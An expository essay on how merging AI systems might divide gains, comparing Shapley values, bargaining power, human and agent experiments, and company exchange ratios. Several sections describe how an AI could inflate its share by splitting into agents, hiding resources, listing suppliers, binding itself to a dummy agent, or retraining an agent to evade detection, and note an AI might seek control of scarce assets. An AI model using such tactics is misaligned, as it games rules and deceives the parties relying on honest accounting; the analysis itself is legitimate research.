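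B's departure is an awkward case because it would raise C from 16.7 to 50, which C would hardly see as a threat. In McQuillin and Sugden's alternative, a departing party gives its resources to a third party. If B gives its compute to A, C gets nothing, and if C gives its compute to A, B gets nothing. These threats also balance at the Shapley value. McQuillin and Sugden consider the bargaining interpretation most compelling when combining two parties' resources never benefits the party left out, a condition that again excludes the 90-unit project.

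Shapley and Shubik had already used the value to measure power in 1954. Their index is a voter's Shapley value in a game where a coalition is worth 1 if it has enough votes to win and 0 otherwise. This equals the fraction of all orders of arrival in which that voter turns a losing group into a winning one. If A, B and C had 50, 30 and 20 votes and needed 60 to pass a decision, their power would be two thirds, one sixth and one sixth, by the same arithmetic as the project that needs 60 units. Giving each AI votes in proportion to its compute would therefore not give it proportional power. This matters only if the parties go on voting after the merger, since a successor that maximizes a fixed weighted sum makes decisions without a vote.

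When players in such a voting game bargain over a prize, their shares need not match the index exactly. *Negotiating Team Formation Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) works out the equilibrium for a five-player example and finds it close to the Shapley values, but the equilibrium changes with the number of rounds.

### Owning what others need

In *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm* (1990), the economists Oliver Hart and John Moore asked who should own a business's assets, taking the Shapley value as the outcome of bargaining. In their account, owners differ from outsiders in whom they can dismiss. An owner can fire individual workers, including the manager, and keep the rest, while an outsider can only stop dealing with the whole firm.

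Suppose B runs a data center that A needs. With the data center, A can make 100 alone and 120 with B's help. A can make nothing without the data center, and B can make nothing without A. If B owns the data center, neither can make anything without the other, so each gets 60. If A owns it, A needs B only for the extra 20, so A gets 110 and B gets 10. B's skill adds 20 in either case, but B gets 50 more when it owns the data center.

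In another of their examples, a tycoon, a boat owner and a chef can organize a voyage worth 120. If the voyage needs all three, they get 40 each. If the tycoon owns the boat, the tycoon and the chef get 60 each. If the chef has to spend 50 preparing before anyone has agreed on terms, the chef will prepare only if the tycoon owns the boat, even though the voyage is worth far more than 50. Marginal Revolution's *Oliver Hart, Nobel Laureate* (2016) says the paper's key lesson is that inessential agents should not be able to block the creation of value.

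In this model, contribution and bargaining power give the same weights because the Shapley value measures both. But the boat owner's share comes from the power to keep the boat in port. AIs that weighted one another by Shapley values would give weight to whoever happened to control scarce assets when they negotiated, and an AI that expected this might try to acquire control instead of being useful.

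### Very many small traders

Contribution and market power also give the same payoffs when each trader is a tiny part of a large market and the worth function is smooth. Under these conditions, the Shapley payoffs equal the payoffs at competitive prices (Hart 1994, *Value Equivalence Theorems*).

In Shapley's glove market, the weights given by contribution and by bargaining power converge as the number of traders grows. The market always has twice as many owners of right gloves as of left gloves, and each pair sells for a dollar.

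| Left gloves | Right gloves | Each left-glove owner gets | Each right-glove owner gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 67 cents | 17 cents |
| 2 | 4 | 73 cents | 13 cents |
| 10 | 20 | 88 cents | 6 cents |
| 100 | 200 | 98 cents | 1 cent |
| Competitive market | | 1 dollar | nothing |

In a competitive market, right gloves are worthless because half of them cannot be paired. The Shapley values approach the same result because a large random group, like the whole market, has about two right gloves for every left one. A newcomer with a left glove therefore nearly always completes a pair and adds a dollar, while one with a right glove nearly always adds nothing.

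The theorem also holds for Shapley's method for parties that can't pay one another, but it fails in general for Harsanyi's solution. Hart and Mas-Colell constructed a market where only one division gives no coalition a reason to defect, and Harsanyi's solution gives a different division.

Forum writers usually imagine mergers between a handful of very large AIs, and this theorem gives little reason to expect contribution and bargaining power to give the same weights in those cases. In the first row of the table, the Shapley value gives the right-glove owners 17 cents each, although competition would leave them nothing.

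### A replaceable supplier

In the 60-unit project, B and C are in the same position as those two right-glove owners. Under the Shapley values, A and C together receive 83.3, but they could earn 100 without B. A could therefore offer C 25 to sign without B and keep 75. B would then offer to sign for less than 25, C would undercut B, and this could continue until both offered their compute for almost nothing.

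In game theory, the core is the set of divisions that no coalition could improve on by leaving. Here it contains only one division, which gives 100 to A and nothing to the others. If B got anything, A and C would do better without B, and A and B would do better without C if C did.

Serrano gives an example with two suppliers who are nearly replaceable. Party 1 makes 54 with either supplier, all three parties together make 60, and no other group makes anything. The Shapley value gives 38, 11 and 11, although parties 1 and 2 get 49 between them and could make 54 without party 3. He compares it with the nucleolus, a division designed to leave the least satisfied coalition as well off as possible, which gives 54, 3 and 3, so each supplier gets half of the 6 it adds when it joins last.

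Serrano also has a procedure that leads to the nucleolus in this example. Party 1 always proposes, and anyone who rejects the proposal renegotiates with party 1 alone. Under Hart and Mas-Colell's rules, party 1 never gets to play the two suppliers against each other. It suffers whenever one of them proposes, because if party 1 refuses, that supplier is removed and party 1 depends on the other.

Montero (2021), in *Coalition Formation in Games with Externalities*, studies another procedure with random proposers. If all parties immediately form a single coalition, their expected payoffs must lie in the core of a game where each coalition's worth is what it would earn in equilibrium.

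If B and C merged before A signed with either, they would become a single indispensable partner and get 50, or 25 each. Dai argues that AIs can merge easily, which would make such a merger more plausible for them than for most suppliers. But A has a strong incentive to sign one of them first. The Shapley value of 16.7 lies between the 25 each would get if they merged and the zero each would get if they competed. It is a reasonable estimate of each one's share only until it is known which will happen.

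### Resources already handed over

In the 90-unit project, C can expect 33.3 while it still holds its 20 units. Suppose C gives them to A, expecting to settle the weights later. A now has 70 units and B has 30, so they can run the project without C. They get 50 each, and C gets nothing. B gains as much from C's transfer as A does, although B received no compute.

The project can go ahead because of C, but C can no longer stop it. McQuillin and Sugden state the underlying principle, that ideally rational parties can't make threats or offers out of payoffs they would get however the negotiation ends. A will have C's 20 units whether or not it reaches a deal with C. In Hart and Mas-Colell's procedure, a party has leverage because it takes its resources with it when it leaves, but C has no resources left to take.

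The Shapley value doesn't settle which answer is right, because it depends on the date the worth function describes. C's value is 33.3 if the function describes what the parties held before the transfer, and zero if it describes what they hold now, since C now adds nothing to any coalition. AIs that want to reward past contributions would have to agree to use the earlier date, and A and B would have no selfish reason to do so.

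The chef who has already prepared for the voyage is better placed than C, because the voyage still can't take place without the chef. C could get similar protection by fixing the weights before it transfers anything, or by taking payment on transfer, as the sellers do in Gul's procedure.

### Strength in war and appetite for risk

A party that is strong in war and weak in production is in the opposite position from C. In the earlier two-party example, a weapon that B could use without loss to itself raised B's share from 10 to 50.

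The Shapley formula can also describe bargaining power. In *Bargaining and Cooperation in Strategic Form Games*, Hart and Mas-Colell (2010) present a procedure, modeled on Nash's theory of threats, in which proposers commit to what they will do if the others refuse. They connect its results to the Shapley value when parties can pay one another. Measures of contribution and bargaining power may therefore come from the same formula applied to different worth functions.

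Parties that contribute equally can also differ in how much they dislike risk. Suppose A and B are both essential to a project worth 100 and take turns proposing a split until one is accepted. Ariel Rubinstein analyzed this procedure in 1982, and Serrano explains that its outcome approaches Nash's solution as the parties become more patient. If A's utility is linear and B's is the square root of its share, A gets two thirds and B gets one third under Nash's solution. The ordinary Shapley value gives them 50 each. Shapley's extended method agrees with Nash's solution for two parties, so it would also give B one third. Whether that third counts as B's contribution is partly a matter of definition.

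The contribution column below gives the ordinary Shapley value, calculated from what the parties could do with their original resources if nobody attacked anyone.

| Case | Share by contribution | Share by bargaining power |
|---|---|---|
| A large market with twice as many right gloves as left | Nearly the whole dollar for left-glove owners | The whole dollar for left-glove owners |
| B or C, either of which A can do without (60 units needed) | 16.7 each | Nothing if they compete, 25 each if they merge first |
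| C, after giving its compute to A (90 units needed) | 33.3 | Nothing |
| B, which adds 20 and can destroy A's 80 for free | 10 | 50 |
| A, which can make 80 alone and has no defense against B | 90 | 50 |
| B, essential but averse to risk | 50 | 33.3 |

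## How people, firms and artificial agents divide joint gains

Game theorists derive these shares for parties who calculate perfectly and care only about their own payoffs. Experimenters have compared the shares with what people do, either by asking outsiders to divide a gain or by letting the parties bargain over it. The outsiders' answers are better evidence of how people reward contribution, because the recipients can't refuse a deal or walk out. When the parties bargain, one that adds a lot can also withhold a lot, so it is hard to tell whether it got its share for what it added or for what it could withhold.

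### Outside judges

For *Fairness through the Lens of Cooperative Game Theory*, de Clippel and Rozen (2020) recruited 286 judges at Brown University, most of them probably students. Each judge looked at seven games with three recipients, saw what every pair and the whole trio could earn, and divided the trio's earnings. A recipient alone could earn nothing. The experiment had three versions:

- For 89 judges, the recipients had answered trivia questions to fill "electronic baskets" with items such as single shoes and bicycle wheels, which were worth money only in combination.
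- For 112 judges, the recipients got the same baskets at random.
- For 85 judges, the recipients were imaginary musicians who could earn a fee as a duo or a trio.

In the first two versions, the recipients in each session received real money according to one randomly chosen decision. The judges' pay didn't depend on their decisions.

One of the seven games has the same structure as the project that needs 60 units of compute, where A needs only one of the other two. The table shows the average divisions as percentages and labels the recipients A, B and C to match.

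| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| Judges, baskets earned in a quiz | 44.3 | 28.6 | 27.2 |
| Judges, baskets assigned at random | 45.8 | 27.9 | 26.3 |
| Judges, musicians | 54.2 | 22.3 | 23.5 |
| Shapley value | 66.7 | 16.7 | 16.7 |
| Core | 100 | 0 | 0 |

The average judge thought A should get more than a third, but less than the Shapley value and far less than A could get by playing B and C off against each other. In all the games that weren't symmetrical, the averages fell close to a line between the equal split and the Shapley value, which means that one number, *d*, describes them fairly well:

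recipient's share = *d* × Shapley value + (1 − *d*) × equal split

The estimates of *d* were 0.37 for both kinds of basket and 0.61 for the musicians. Within each version, the formula accounted for about 98% of the variation in how far the average shares departed from equality.

Dropping the null player condition from Shapley's axioms gives this formula. Suppose A and B can earn 1 together and C, the outsider, adds nothing. Symmetry requires A and B to get the same amount, but without the null player condition C can get something too. Additivity and symmetry together then require the outsider to get the same amount whichever pair does the earning. Any game in which nobody earns anything alone is a combination of these pair games and one that needs all three players, so the outsider's amount determines the division in all of them. The result is the Shapley value if the outsider gets nothing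 and the equal split if the outsider gets a third.

The judges' choices fell between equal division and the Shapley value. A recipient who added nothing to any group has a Shapley value of zero, but still got an average of 19% of the money in the quiz version, 22% with random baskets and 16% in the musicians version. Only about three judges in ten gave that recipient nothing.

The averages also conceal a lot of disagreement. In the three versions, 33%, 40% and 18% of the judges split the money exactly equally whenever the total was divisible by three. Without them, the estimates of *d* rise to 0.52, 0.60 and 0.73. (These figures leave out 12 judges who split the money unequally even when the recipients were interchangeable.)

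This is fairly good evidence that contribution influences how people divide gains when nobody can exert power. It does not show why the judges favored A. The judges could see from the table of what each pair could earn both how much A added and how badly the others needed A, and they could have been responding to either.

### Recipients who could earn something alone

AIs considering a merger can usually achieve something separately, unlike the recipients in those games. d'Eon and Larson (2020) added stand-alone earnings in *Testing Axioms Against Human Reward Divisions in Cooperative Games*. They hired 100 online workers for each of two experiments and kept 75 and 74, respectively, after removing careless answers. The workers divided 60 pieces of gold among Alice, Bob and Charlie, fictional players of a video game.

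Several of the games had identical Shapley values but reached them in different ways. Two of them both give 30, 15 and 15:

| | A, B, C alone | A and B | A and C | B and C | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First game | 40, 10, 10 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Second game | 0, 0, 0 | 45 | 45 | 15 | 60 |

People who divided by the Shapley value, or by any mixture of it with an equal split, would treat these games alike, but the workers divided more unequally in the first. Fourteen of the 75 gave close to 40, 10 and 10, the amounts each player could earn alone. In a version where A could earn 15 alone and the others nothing, only three did so. The equal split was the most common answer, and at least 25 workers chose it in every game.

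The second experiment tested whether stand-alone earnings could mislead people. In one game, A and B could each earn 2 pieces of gold alone and C nothing. A and B could earn 38 together, A and C 40, and B and C 10. B and C contribute equally when averaged over all orders of arrival, so the Shapley value is again 30, 15 and 15. In this game and five similar ones, most answers lay between an equal split and 30, 30, 0. The workers tended to treat B as A's equal and give C less, even when B could earn only 2 more than C alone, out of a total of 60. In four of the six games, nobody chose the Shapley value.

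d'Eon and Larson concluded that people's divisions violate additivity as well as the null player axiom, so the one-number formula fails. The formula may still be a good description of games in which nobody can earn anything alone, since those are the only ones de Clippel and Rozen tried. Among the rules for dividing a gain, the proportional Shapley value leans the same way as these workers, because it also gives extra credit for stand-alone worth.

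The experiment can't show whether the workers were rewarding productivity or conceding to a strong bargaining position, because what a player can earn alone measures its productivity and is also its fallback if no deal is reached.

### The parties bargain for themselves

Experiments with actual bargaining go back to 1954, when Gerhard Kalisch, John Milnor, John Nash and Evar Nering had groups of four to seven people negotiate face to face. According to d'Eon and Larson, players often split their rewards equally, and those in powerful positions rarely exploited their power.

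In 1977 Keith Murnighan and Alvin Roth tested a game in which an essential player needed only one of two interchangeable partners, the same structure as the 60-unit project. *Characterizing Multiplayer Free-Form Bargaining* (Lu and Stancsics, 2024) reports that the outcomes were close to the Shapley value, and that the essential player got less when the players could communicate more. The Shapley value would give that player about 67%, whereas de Clippel and Rozen's judges gave 44% to 54%. The difference might be a rough estimate of what the essential player gains from being able to bargain, though the experiments took place decades apart with different people.

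Nash returned to the subject with Rosemarie Nagel, Axel Ockenfels and Reinhard Selten in 2012. In their experiment, three players bargained 40 times in a row, and each time the procedure appointed one of them to divide the money. De Clippel and Rozen report that the appointed player always took the largest share or split the money equally, so the division varied widely depending on who was appointed. Power clearly differed from contribution here, because being appointed doesn't change what a player adds to any coalition.

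Lu and Stancsics let people negotiate more freely, giving three players five minutes to reach a deal in an unrestricted chat. One "big" player was essential. The two "small" players were interchangeable, but including both produced more than including one. Players who did better on an earlier task were more likely to be the big player. Lu and Stancsics varied how much the big player could produce with just one small player, which changed how easily the big player could do without the other.

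The big player's share rose with this bargaining power, but neither the Shapley value nor the nucleolus predicted the amounts well. The two rules can differ a lot in games like this, as in Serrano's example of two nearly replaceable suppliers. The nucleolus did predict the pattern across treatments, and the outcomes looked like a mixture of the nucleolus and an equal split. Big players got high payoffs only when they left out one small player, which wasted part of the possible gain.

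In a further treatment, a player who added nothing to any coalition still received about a fifth of the total on average, close to what de Clippel and Rozen's outside judges gave such a player. Neither contribution nor bargaining power explains this payment, because the player had nothing to contribute or withhold. A preference for equality probably explains it, and AIs with unrelated goals might not have one.

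Lu and Stancsics can't separate the big player's power from its contribution. When the big player needs only one partner to produce most of the gain, it can more easily threaten to exclude the other, but its marginal contributions also rise, which raises its Shapley value.

### Agents trained to negotiate

*Negotiating Team Formation Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, from a DeepMind group led by Yoram Bachrach, tested artificial agents that started with no human sense of fairness. The agents were small neural networks that learned by trial and error, each trained only to increase its own reward. Five agents held about 6 units of a resource each, with some variation, and a team needed 15 units to win a prize. The winning team divided the prize, and the other agents got nothing.

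In one setting, a randomly chosen agent proposed a team and a division of the prize, and the members accepted or declined. If anyone declined, there was some chance the game would end with no prize. In the other, the agents moved around a 15-by-15 grid, gathered on colored patches and announced how much they wanted. A team won when the agents on one patch had enough units and their demands totaled no more than the prize.

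The researchers averaged the results over 20 sets of holdings, with 200 training runs for the first setting and 100 for the second. In both settings, most agents' average rewards were close to their Shapley values. In the rarer games where some agents had much stronger positions than others, the strong agents got more than the weak ones, but rewards were divided more equally than Shapley values would imply.

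This is weaker support for the Shapley value than it appears. When the agents' positions are nearly equal, each has a Shapley value of about 20%, and an equal split predicts almost the same shares. The match was worse in the unequal games, where the two predictions differ more. A second set of games with less variation in holdings produced a closer match, but most of its Shapley values were also near 20%.

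The researchers thought the agents departed from the Shapley value because of the training itself, in which every agent has to adapt while the others are changing too. Difficulty in working out the value was probably not the cause, since a smaller network learned to predict Shapley values accurately from examples, and telling the negotiating agents everyone's Shapley value didn't change the pattern.

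They also compared the trained agents with simple programs that used fixed rules for fair division. One sought shares in proportion to each team member's units and earned 17.8% of the prize on average. Another sought shares in proportion to Shapley values and earned 18.5%. A trained agent in the same position did slightly better, earning 20.3%. Part of the reason may be that the programs turned down exactly fair offers half the time.

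For the most part, this study can't separate contribution from power, because the researchers treat the Shapley value as a measure of negotiating strength, and an agent's units matter only through the teams it can complete. But one test on the grid does separate them. The researchers moved the starting position of the agent with the most units from right beside a patch to ten squares away and kept everything else the same. Its contribution to every possible team was unchanged, but its share fell substantially because the others had time to form a team without it. An AI that was slow to reach the negotiations could get a smaller share for the same reason.

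### Language-model agents

Those agents learned one game and could do nothing else. Current AI agents mostly use large language models, which were trained on a lot of text about fairness, bargaining and game theory. They might therefore divide gains more as people do, or they might recognize the Shapley value and apply it, but recent work hasn't yet established which.

*Shapley-Coop* (2025) gives self-interested language-model agents a procedure for negotiating prices and assigning credit. In tests on social dilemmas, longer games and software development tasks, it reports better cooperation and fairer credit. But the procedure has the agents reason in terms of Shapley values, so their divisions are not evidence of how they would have split the gains without it.

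*Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) studies which partners LLM agents choose. It assumes that each agent's preferences depend only on who else is in its group, so there is no joint gain to bargain over. Putting every agent in one group produced less value per agent than smaller groups did, despite the wider range of abilities, because coordination was costly. Advocates of a single merged AI expect the opposite, since one successor would not need to coordinate with other agents.

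*Dynamic Coalition Formation and Communication Pricing in Skill-Based Agentic AI Systems* (2026) computes Shapley values in a simulation with artificially generated agents and leaves tests with real language models to a later study. Such a simulation can test whether a payment rule works as designed, but not whether agents would agree to it.

A more direct test would have language-model agents negotiate over the 60-unit project without any mention of Shapley values. Repeating it with an outside model dividing the money would help separate what the agents consider a fair return for contribution from what they can get by bargaining.

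### Company mergers

Company mergers are the closest existing parallel to a merger of AIs, but they are simpler in that the owners of both companies want money. They only have to divide the profits and don't need to weight different goals.

When one company buys another with its own shares, the exchange ratio is the number of the buyer's shares that the target's shareholders receive for each share they hold. The ratio determines how much of the combined company each side's shareholders will own. One way to set it is a contribution analysis, which compares what each company brings to the combined earnings or revenue.

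Suppose company A earns 60 million dollars a year and has 100 million shares, and company B earns 40 million and has 50 million shares. Savings from a merger would raise their joint earnings from 100 million to 120 million. If the owners care only about annual earnings, A's owners will accept any deal that leaves them at least 60 million, and B's owners any deal that leaves them at least 40 million. Both will therefore accept any exchange ratio from 1 to 2 A shares per B share.

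| Basis for the deal | B's part of the 120 million | Shares in A for each share in B |
|---|---|---|
| The least B's owners would accept | 40 million | 1.00 |
| Each company's contribution to earnings | 48 million | 1.33 |
| Shapley value | 50 million | 1.43 |
| The most A's owners would accept | 60 million | 2.00 |

A contribution analysis gives B 40% of the combined company because B brings 40% of the present earnings. This is the two-party version of the proportional Shapley value, while the ordinary Shapley value divides the savings from the merger equally. Neither method depends on which company's factories or customers make the savings possible.

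An exchange ratio alone can't show whether a company was paid for its contribution or its bargaining power. If the two companies agreed on 1.7, B's owners might have persuaded A that B was growing faster than its current earnings suggested, or they might have had an offer from another buyer. To separate the two explanations, one would have to compare many mergers in which the companies made similar contributions but differed in how much they needed each other.

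## Who counts as a contributor, and how contributions can be measured

The Shapley value depends on how many parties there are and what each possible coalition would achieve by itself. When two companies merge, everyone knows the number of parties, and auditors have checked what each one earns. AIs planning a merger may lack this information, because an AI could run as one agent or as a hundred, and nobody has a record of what each coalition would have achieved. An AI that can influence either input can therefore change its share without contributing more.

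### Splitting and joining

In the project that needs 90 units of compute, A, B and C are all essential and get 33.3 each. Suppose A divides its 50 units between two agents that negotiate separately. There are now four parties, the project fails if any of them stays out, and each gets 25. A's total rises from 33.3 to 50, although A brings the same compute and the project is still worth 100.

Burnat and Davidson (2026) give a general formula for this in *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution*. If *n* parties are all essential and one splits into *k* pieces that are also all essential, its share rises from 1/*n* to *k*/(*n* + *k* − 1). For A, the second piece adds 16.7 points, the third adds 10 and the fourth adds 6.7. A should stop there, with four pieces of 12.5 units that together get 66.7 points. If it used five pieces of 10 units, the project could go ahead with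 any one of them missing, and A's total would fall to 47.6.

Splitting can reduce a contributor's total share, and in some projects contributors get a larger combined share by joining together. The table shows the combined share of whoever splits or joins.

| Units needed | Change | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | A splits into 25 and 25 | 33.3 | 50 |
| 90 | C splits into 10 and 10 | 33.3 | 16.7 |
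| 90 | B and C join | 66.7 | 50 |
| 60 | A splits into 25 and 25 | 66.7 | 50 |
| 60 | B and C join | 33.3 | 50 |

C loses by splitting because A and B already have 80 units and need only 10 more. Either of C's agents can supply those 10, so neither is essential. *False-Name Manipulations in Weighted Voting Games* (2014) proves limits for voting games, which have the same mathematics as these projects. With *n* parties, splitting in two can multiply a party's share by at most 2*n*/(*n* + 1) and divide it by at most (*n* + 1)/2. For three parties the limits are 1.5 and 2, and the first two rows of the table reach them.

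According to *Coalitional Games in Open Anonymous Environments*, by Yokoo, Conitzer and colleagues, no rule can always treat interchangeable parties alike, pay out the whole gain, and keep parties from profiting by splitting in two. If two parties are both needed to produce any gain, a rule that meets the first two conditions must give each of them half. If one of them then splits into two parties that are both needed, the rule must give each of the three a third, so the one that split now gets two thirds.

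The Banzhaf value, a relative of the Shapley value, can leave part of the total unassigned. It averages what a party adds over all the coalitions the others could form, treating each as equally likely. In the 90-unit project it gives A, B and C 25 each, leaving 25 of the 100 unassigned. If A splits into two agents, each of the four agents gets 12.5, so A still has 25. But if the parties rescale the shares to total 100, A again goes from 33.3 to 50 by splitting.

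Splitting can also take from parties whose work hasn't changed. Suppose a factory has one owner and ten workers, and each worker produces 1 unit if the owner takes part. As with Shapley's landlord and peasants, the owner gets half of the output, 5 units, and each worker gets 0.5. If the factory has two owners and needs both, a worker adds something only after both have arrived, which happens in a third of the possible orders. The workers' total falls from 5 to 3.33, and the owners' total rises from 5 to 6.67.

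In the 90-unit project, A could instead keep all its compute and announce that it will never act without the consent of a new agent, D, which owns nothing. No coalition can then succeed without D, so the null player axiom doesn't apply to D, and A and D together get 50. An AI that can bind itself by rewriting its own code might find this easier than dividing its hardware.

### Deciding who belongs together

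One remedy is to decide who belongs together before calculating anything. Guillermo Owen's version of the Shapley value starts from this grouping, called a coalition structure, and counts only the orders of arrival in which members of the same bloc arrive consecutively. Kępczyński and Skibski (2025) note in *Union Shapley Value* that a bloc facing separate individuals then gets the same total as it would as a single party. If A's two agents are grouped in one bloc, they get 16.7 each and A's total returns to 33.3.

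A true list is hard to get. A has no reason to admit that both agents are its own. In the 60-unit project, B and C would gain by claiming to be a bloc even if they were unrelated. In the 90-unit project, A would want B and C listed together.

If two agents have the same utility function, their weights add up. To prevent this, the parties to a merger could agree to count each utility function once, however many agents have it. A party with two agents could get around this rule by giving the second slightly different goals. The rule would also disadvantage two independent AIs that happened to have the same goals.

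Even with a true list of contributors, a bloc's contribution can be measured in more than one way. Kępczyński and Skibski imagine four players, where A and B together make one unit of a good, C and D together make another, and no other combination makes anything. Treated as a single party, A and B have a Shapley value of 1, and so do A and C. But total output falls from two units to one if A and B leave, and to zero if A and C leave. Kępczyński and Skibski's measure, which is based on the effect of removing a group, therefore gives A and C twice the value of A and B. It isn't designed to divide a total, but a bloc negotiating as a whole could reasonably appeal to it.

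### Counting resources instead of parties

The other remedy is to value what the parties bring, regardless of who they are. If each AI's share is its fraction of the total compute, A gets 50 whether it takes part as one agent or as fifty.

Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Faithful Group Shapley Value*, reach a similar rule for paying people who supply training data. They call splitting a dataset among several accounts a "shell company attack", and show that it is profitable on average when the third difference of the worth function is positive. This happens when returns diminish at a slowing rate. With the square-root worth function, for example, A's share would rise from 45.6 to about 50.1 if it split in two. When worth grows with the square of compute, the third difference is zero and splitting changes nothing.

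Their remedy is to calculate a Shapley value for each data point and give each owner the sum. They prove that this is the only method that satisfies versions of Shapley's axioms and also keeps a group's value the same however the other data is divided among owners. If we apply it to identical units of compute, every unit gets an equal amount by symmetry, so the shares are 50, 30 and 20 in both the 60-unit and the 90-unit projects. Protecting the Shapley value against splitting therefore turns it back into the simplest measure of contribution, the endowment. The shares no longer reflect how much the project needed each party, which was what made the Shapley value attractive.

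When resources differ in kind, their units differ in value, and a party may also be able to gain by hiding some of what it owns. Yokoo and colleagues describe a case that works like Shapley's market with one left glove and two right ones, except that one party owns both right gloves. Valuing the gloves one at a time gives that party 33.3 out of 100. If it hides one right glove, the remaining two gloves are both essential and it gets 50. An AI that owned two interchangeable data centers could likewise gain by hiding one of them.

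Yokoo and colleagues also propose a division rule, the anonymity-proof core, under which no one gains by splitting, joining or hiding. It may not exist for every game, so they offer a weaker version that always exists.

The size-weighted Shapley value uses compute and also accounts for who is essential, but splitting a contributor into several agents can change its share. In the 90-unit project, the shares are 50, 30 and 20 whether or not A splits, but C's share drops from 20 to 2.2 if C splits into 10 and 10. In the 60-unit project, splitting in two would reduce A's share from 83.9 to 50.6. Plain compute is therefore the safer choice for parties who can't tell which agents belong together.

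### Suppliers and other upstream contributors

A factory owner might tell the workers that there would be no factory without the owner's capital. A worker could reply that there would also be no factory without the people who built it and the engineer who designed the machines, so if contribution is what counts, they should be included too.

Adding the builder and the engineer hurts the worker who proposes it. If they and the owner are all essential, each worker gets 0.25 instead of 0.5, and the builder, the engineer and the owner get 2.5 each. The owner previously got 5. In a merger, A could use the same argument deliberately. If A lists its chip supplier and its electricity supplier as parties to the 90-unit project, there are five essential parties with 20 each. A and its suppliers get 60 together, and B and C each fall from 33.3 to 20. B and C would then list their own suppliers, and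 the same argument would apply to the suppliers of those suppliers.

Treating A and its suppliers as a bloc gives the bloc 33.3, leaves B and C unaffected, and requires A to settle with its suppliers out of its own share. This works less well when the parties have a supplier in common. If one company made the chips for all three AIs, it would belong to no single bloc, and as a fourth essential party it would get 25.

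Another approach uses the order in which things were made. Burnat and Davidson mention a variant of the Shapley value for data that accounts for which items derive from which. The simplest way to do this is to count only the orders of arrival that put an original before anything made from it. If A's chip supplier always arrives before A, it never arrives last, so it gets nothing in the 90-unit project. But A arrives last in half of the remaining orders, so A gets 50 percent and B and C get 25 percent each. Listing the supplier still raises A's share by 16.7 percentage points.

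The parties could instead count only those who can still refuse. That would exclude suppliers who have already been paid, but it would make the list depend on bargaining power. Whether the people who built an AI's resources have a moral claim to those resources is a separate question.

### Guessing the worth of coalitions that never form

Once the parties agree on a list of contributors, they need a worth function, which assigns a value to every possible coalition. Three AIs can form 7 coalitions, 10 can form 1,023, and 30 can form more than a billion. In a merger, usually only one of these will exist. The parties may know what each of them can do alone, but someone has to estimate the worth of nearly every coalition between those and the full merger, and each party has an interest in the estimates.

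The number of coalitions is the easier problem. *Split-Merge Dynamics for Shapley-Fair Coalition Formation* (2026) notes that exact Shapley values are NP-hard to compute, so no known method stays fast as the number of parties grows. The usual solution is to estimate a party's value by averaging how much it adds across randomly drawn orders of arrival.

The error depends on how much the party's contribution varies from one order to another. Luo, Pei and colleagues (2022), in *On Shapley Value in Data Assemblage Under Independent Utility*, give the standard estimate of the number of orders needed:

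number of orders ≈ *z*² × *σ*² / *ε*²

Here *ε* is the error the parties will tolerate, *σ* is the standard deviation of the contribution, and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. In the 60-unit project, C adds 100 in one order out of six and nothing in the others, so *σ* is about 37. Finding C's share to within 1 point would take about 5,300 random orders, and to within 0.1 points about 530,000. Sampling is unnecessary in this example, because three parties have only six possible orders. The formula doesn't depend on the number of parties. According to Burnat and Davidson, if the estimates have to be accurate for every party at once, the required number of orders grows only with the logarithm of the number of parties.

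That is accurate enough for a few large AIs, but it could give small parties badly wrong shares. Luo and colleagues point out, and found in their experiments, that an error of 0.1% of the total may be larger than a small contributor's whole share. If 10,000 small parties divided half of the gain, each would get 0.005% of the total on average, and a 0.1% error would be twenty times that.

Sampling also does not improve the guesses about what each coalition is worth. Each random order still requires estimates for several coalitions that never formed. If everyone overestimates what A and B could do without C, more samples will reduce the sampling error but not the error from that overestimate.

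Some worth functions make all this unnecessary. Luo and colleagues study data collections that are worth the sum of their records' individual values, and compute exact Shapley values for them far faster than earlier methods. In the simplest case, when three owners each hold a copy of the same record, each gets a third of its value. AIs that would make many of the same discoveries could divide the credit this way, but as in the square-root case, they would gain nothing by merging. These shortcuts therefore become less useful as the case for a merger gets stronger.

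### Paying for contributions in machine learning

Unlike AIs that are merging, people who train a model on pooled data can leave out one contributor's data, train the model again and measure how much worse it gets. Even then, Lee and colleagues note, the Shapley value gives small coalitions a lot of influence, although a large language model trained on very little data produces nothing meaningful. They suggest a size threshold, arguing that models trained on too little data are all about as bad as one trained on noise.

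Burnat and Davidson tested how well such payments resist cheating. In their simulation, eight providers supplied 60 examples each to train a classifier, and one of them tried to increase its payment. The table shows that provider's total payment as a multiple of what it would have earned honestly.

| Attack | Ordinary Shapley value | Similar examples count as one | True owners known |
|---|---|---|---|
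| Splitting data among three accounts | 1.60 | 1.61 | 1.00 |
| Splitting, and copying examples exactly | 1.74 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Splitting, with slightly altered copies | 1.74 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

The method in the middle column groups nearly identical examples and calculates the Shapley value of each group, which removes the profit from copying. It does nothing against plain splitting, because two halves of a dataset don't resemble each other. Only knowledge of who owned each account brought the payment back to the honest level. A looser similarity test grouped examples from unrelated providers, which raised the payment for plain splitting to 1.84 times the honest level. Strict tests worked for images and looser ones for text.

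If an AI divides its compute between two agents, the defense against copied data would not detect the split, because one rack of chips isn't a copy of another. If both agents ran the same underlying model, comparing their code might reveal the split, but the AI could retrain one of them first.

Some of these schemes pay in copies of the finished model instead of money. A model costs almost nothing to copy, so everyone could have the full version, and the designers deliberately give smaller contributors a worse one. Filter, Möller and Özçep (2025), in *A Ratio-Based Shapley Value for Collaborative Machine Learning*, use this formula, which comes from earlier work by Rachael Sim and colleagues:

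quality of a party's copy = (its contribution / the largest contribution)^*ρ* × quality of the full model

With Shapley values of 50, 30 and 20 and *ρ* set to 1, A gets the full model, B gets one 60% as good and C gets one 40% as good. With *ρ* set to 0, everyone gets the full model. A merged AI's inventions could in principle be shared this way, but matter and energy could not. Degrading C's copy gives A nothing extra, so the main reason to do it is to encourage parties to contribute more.

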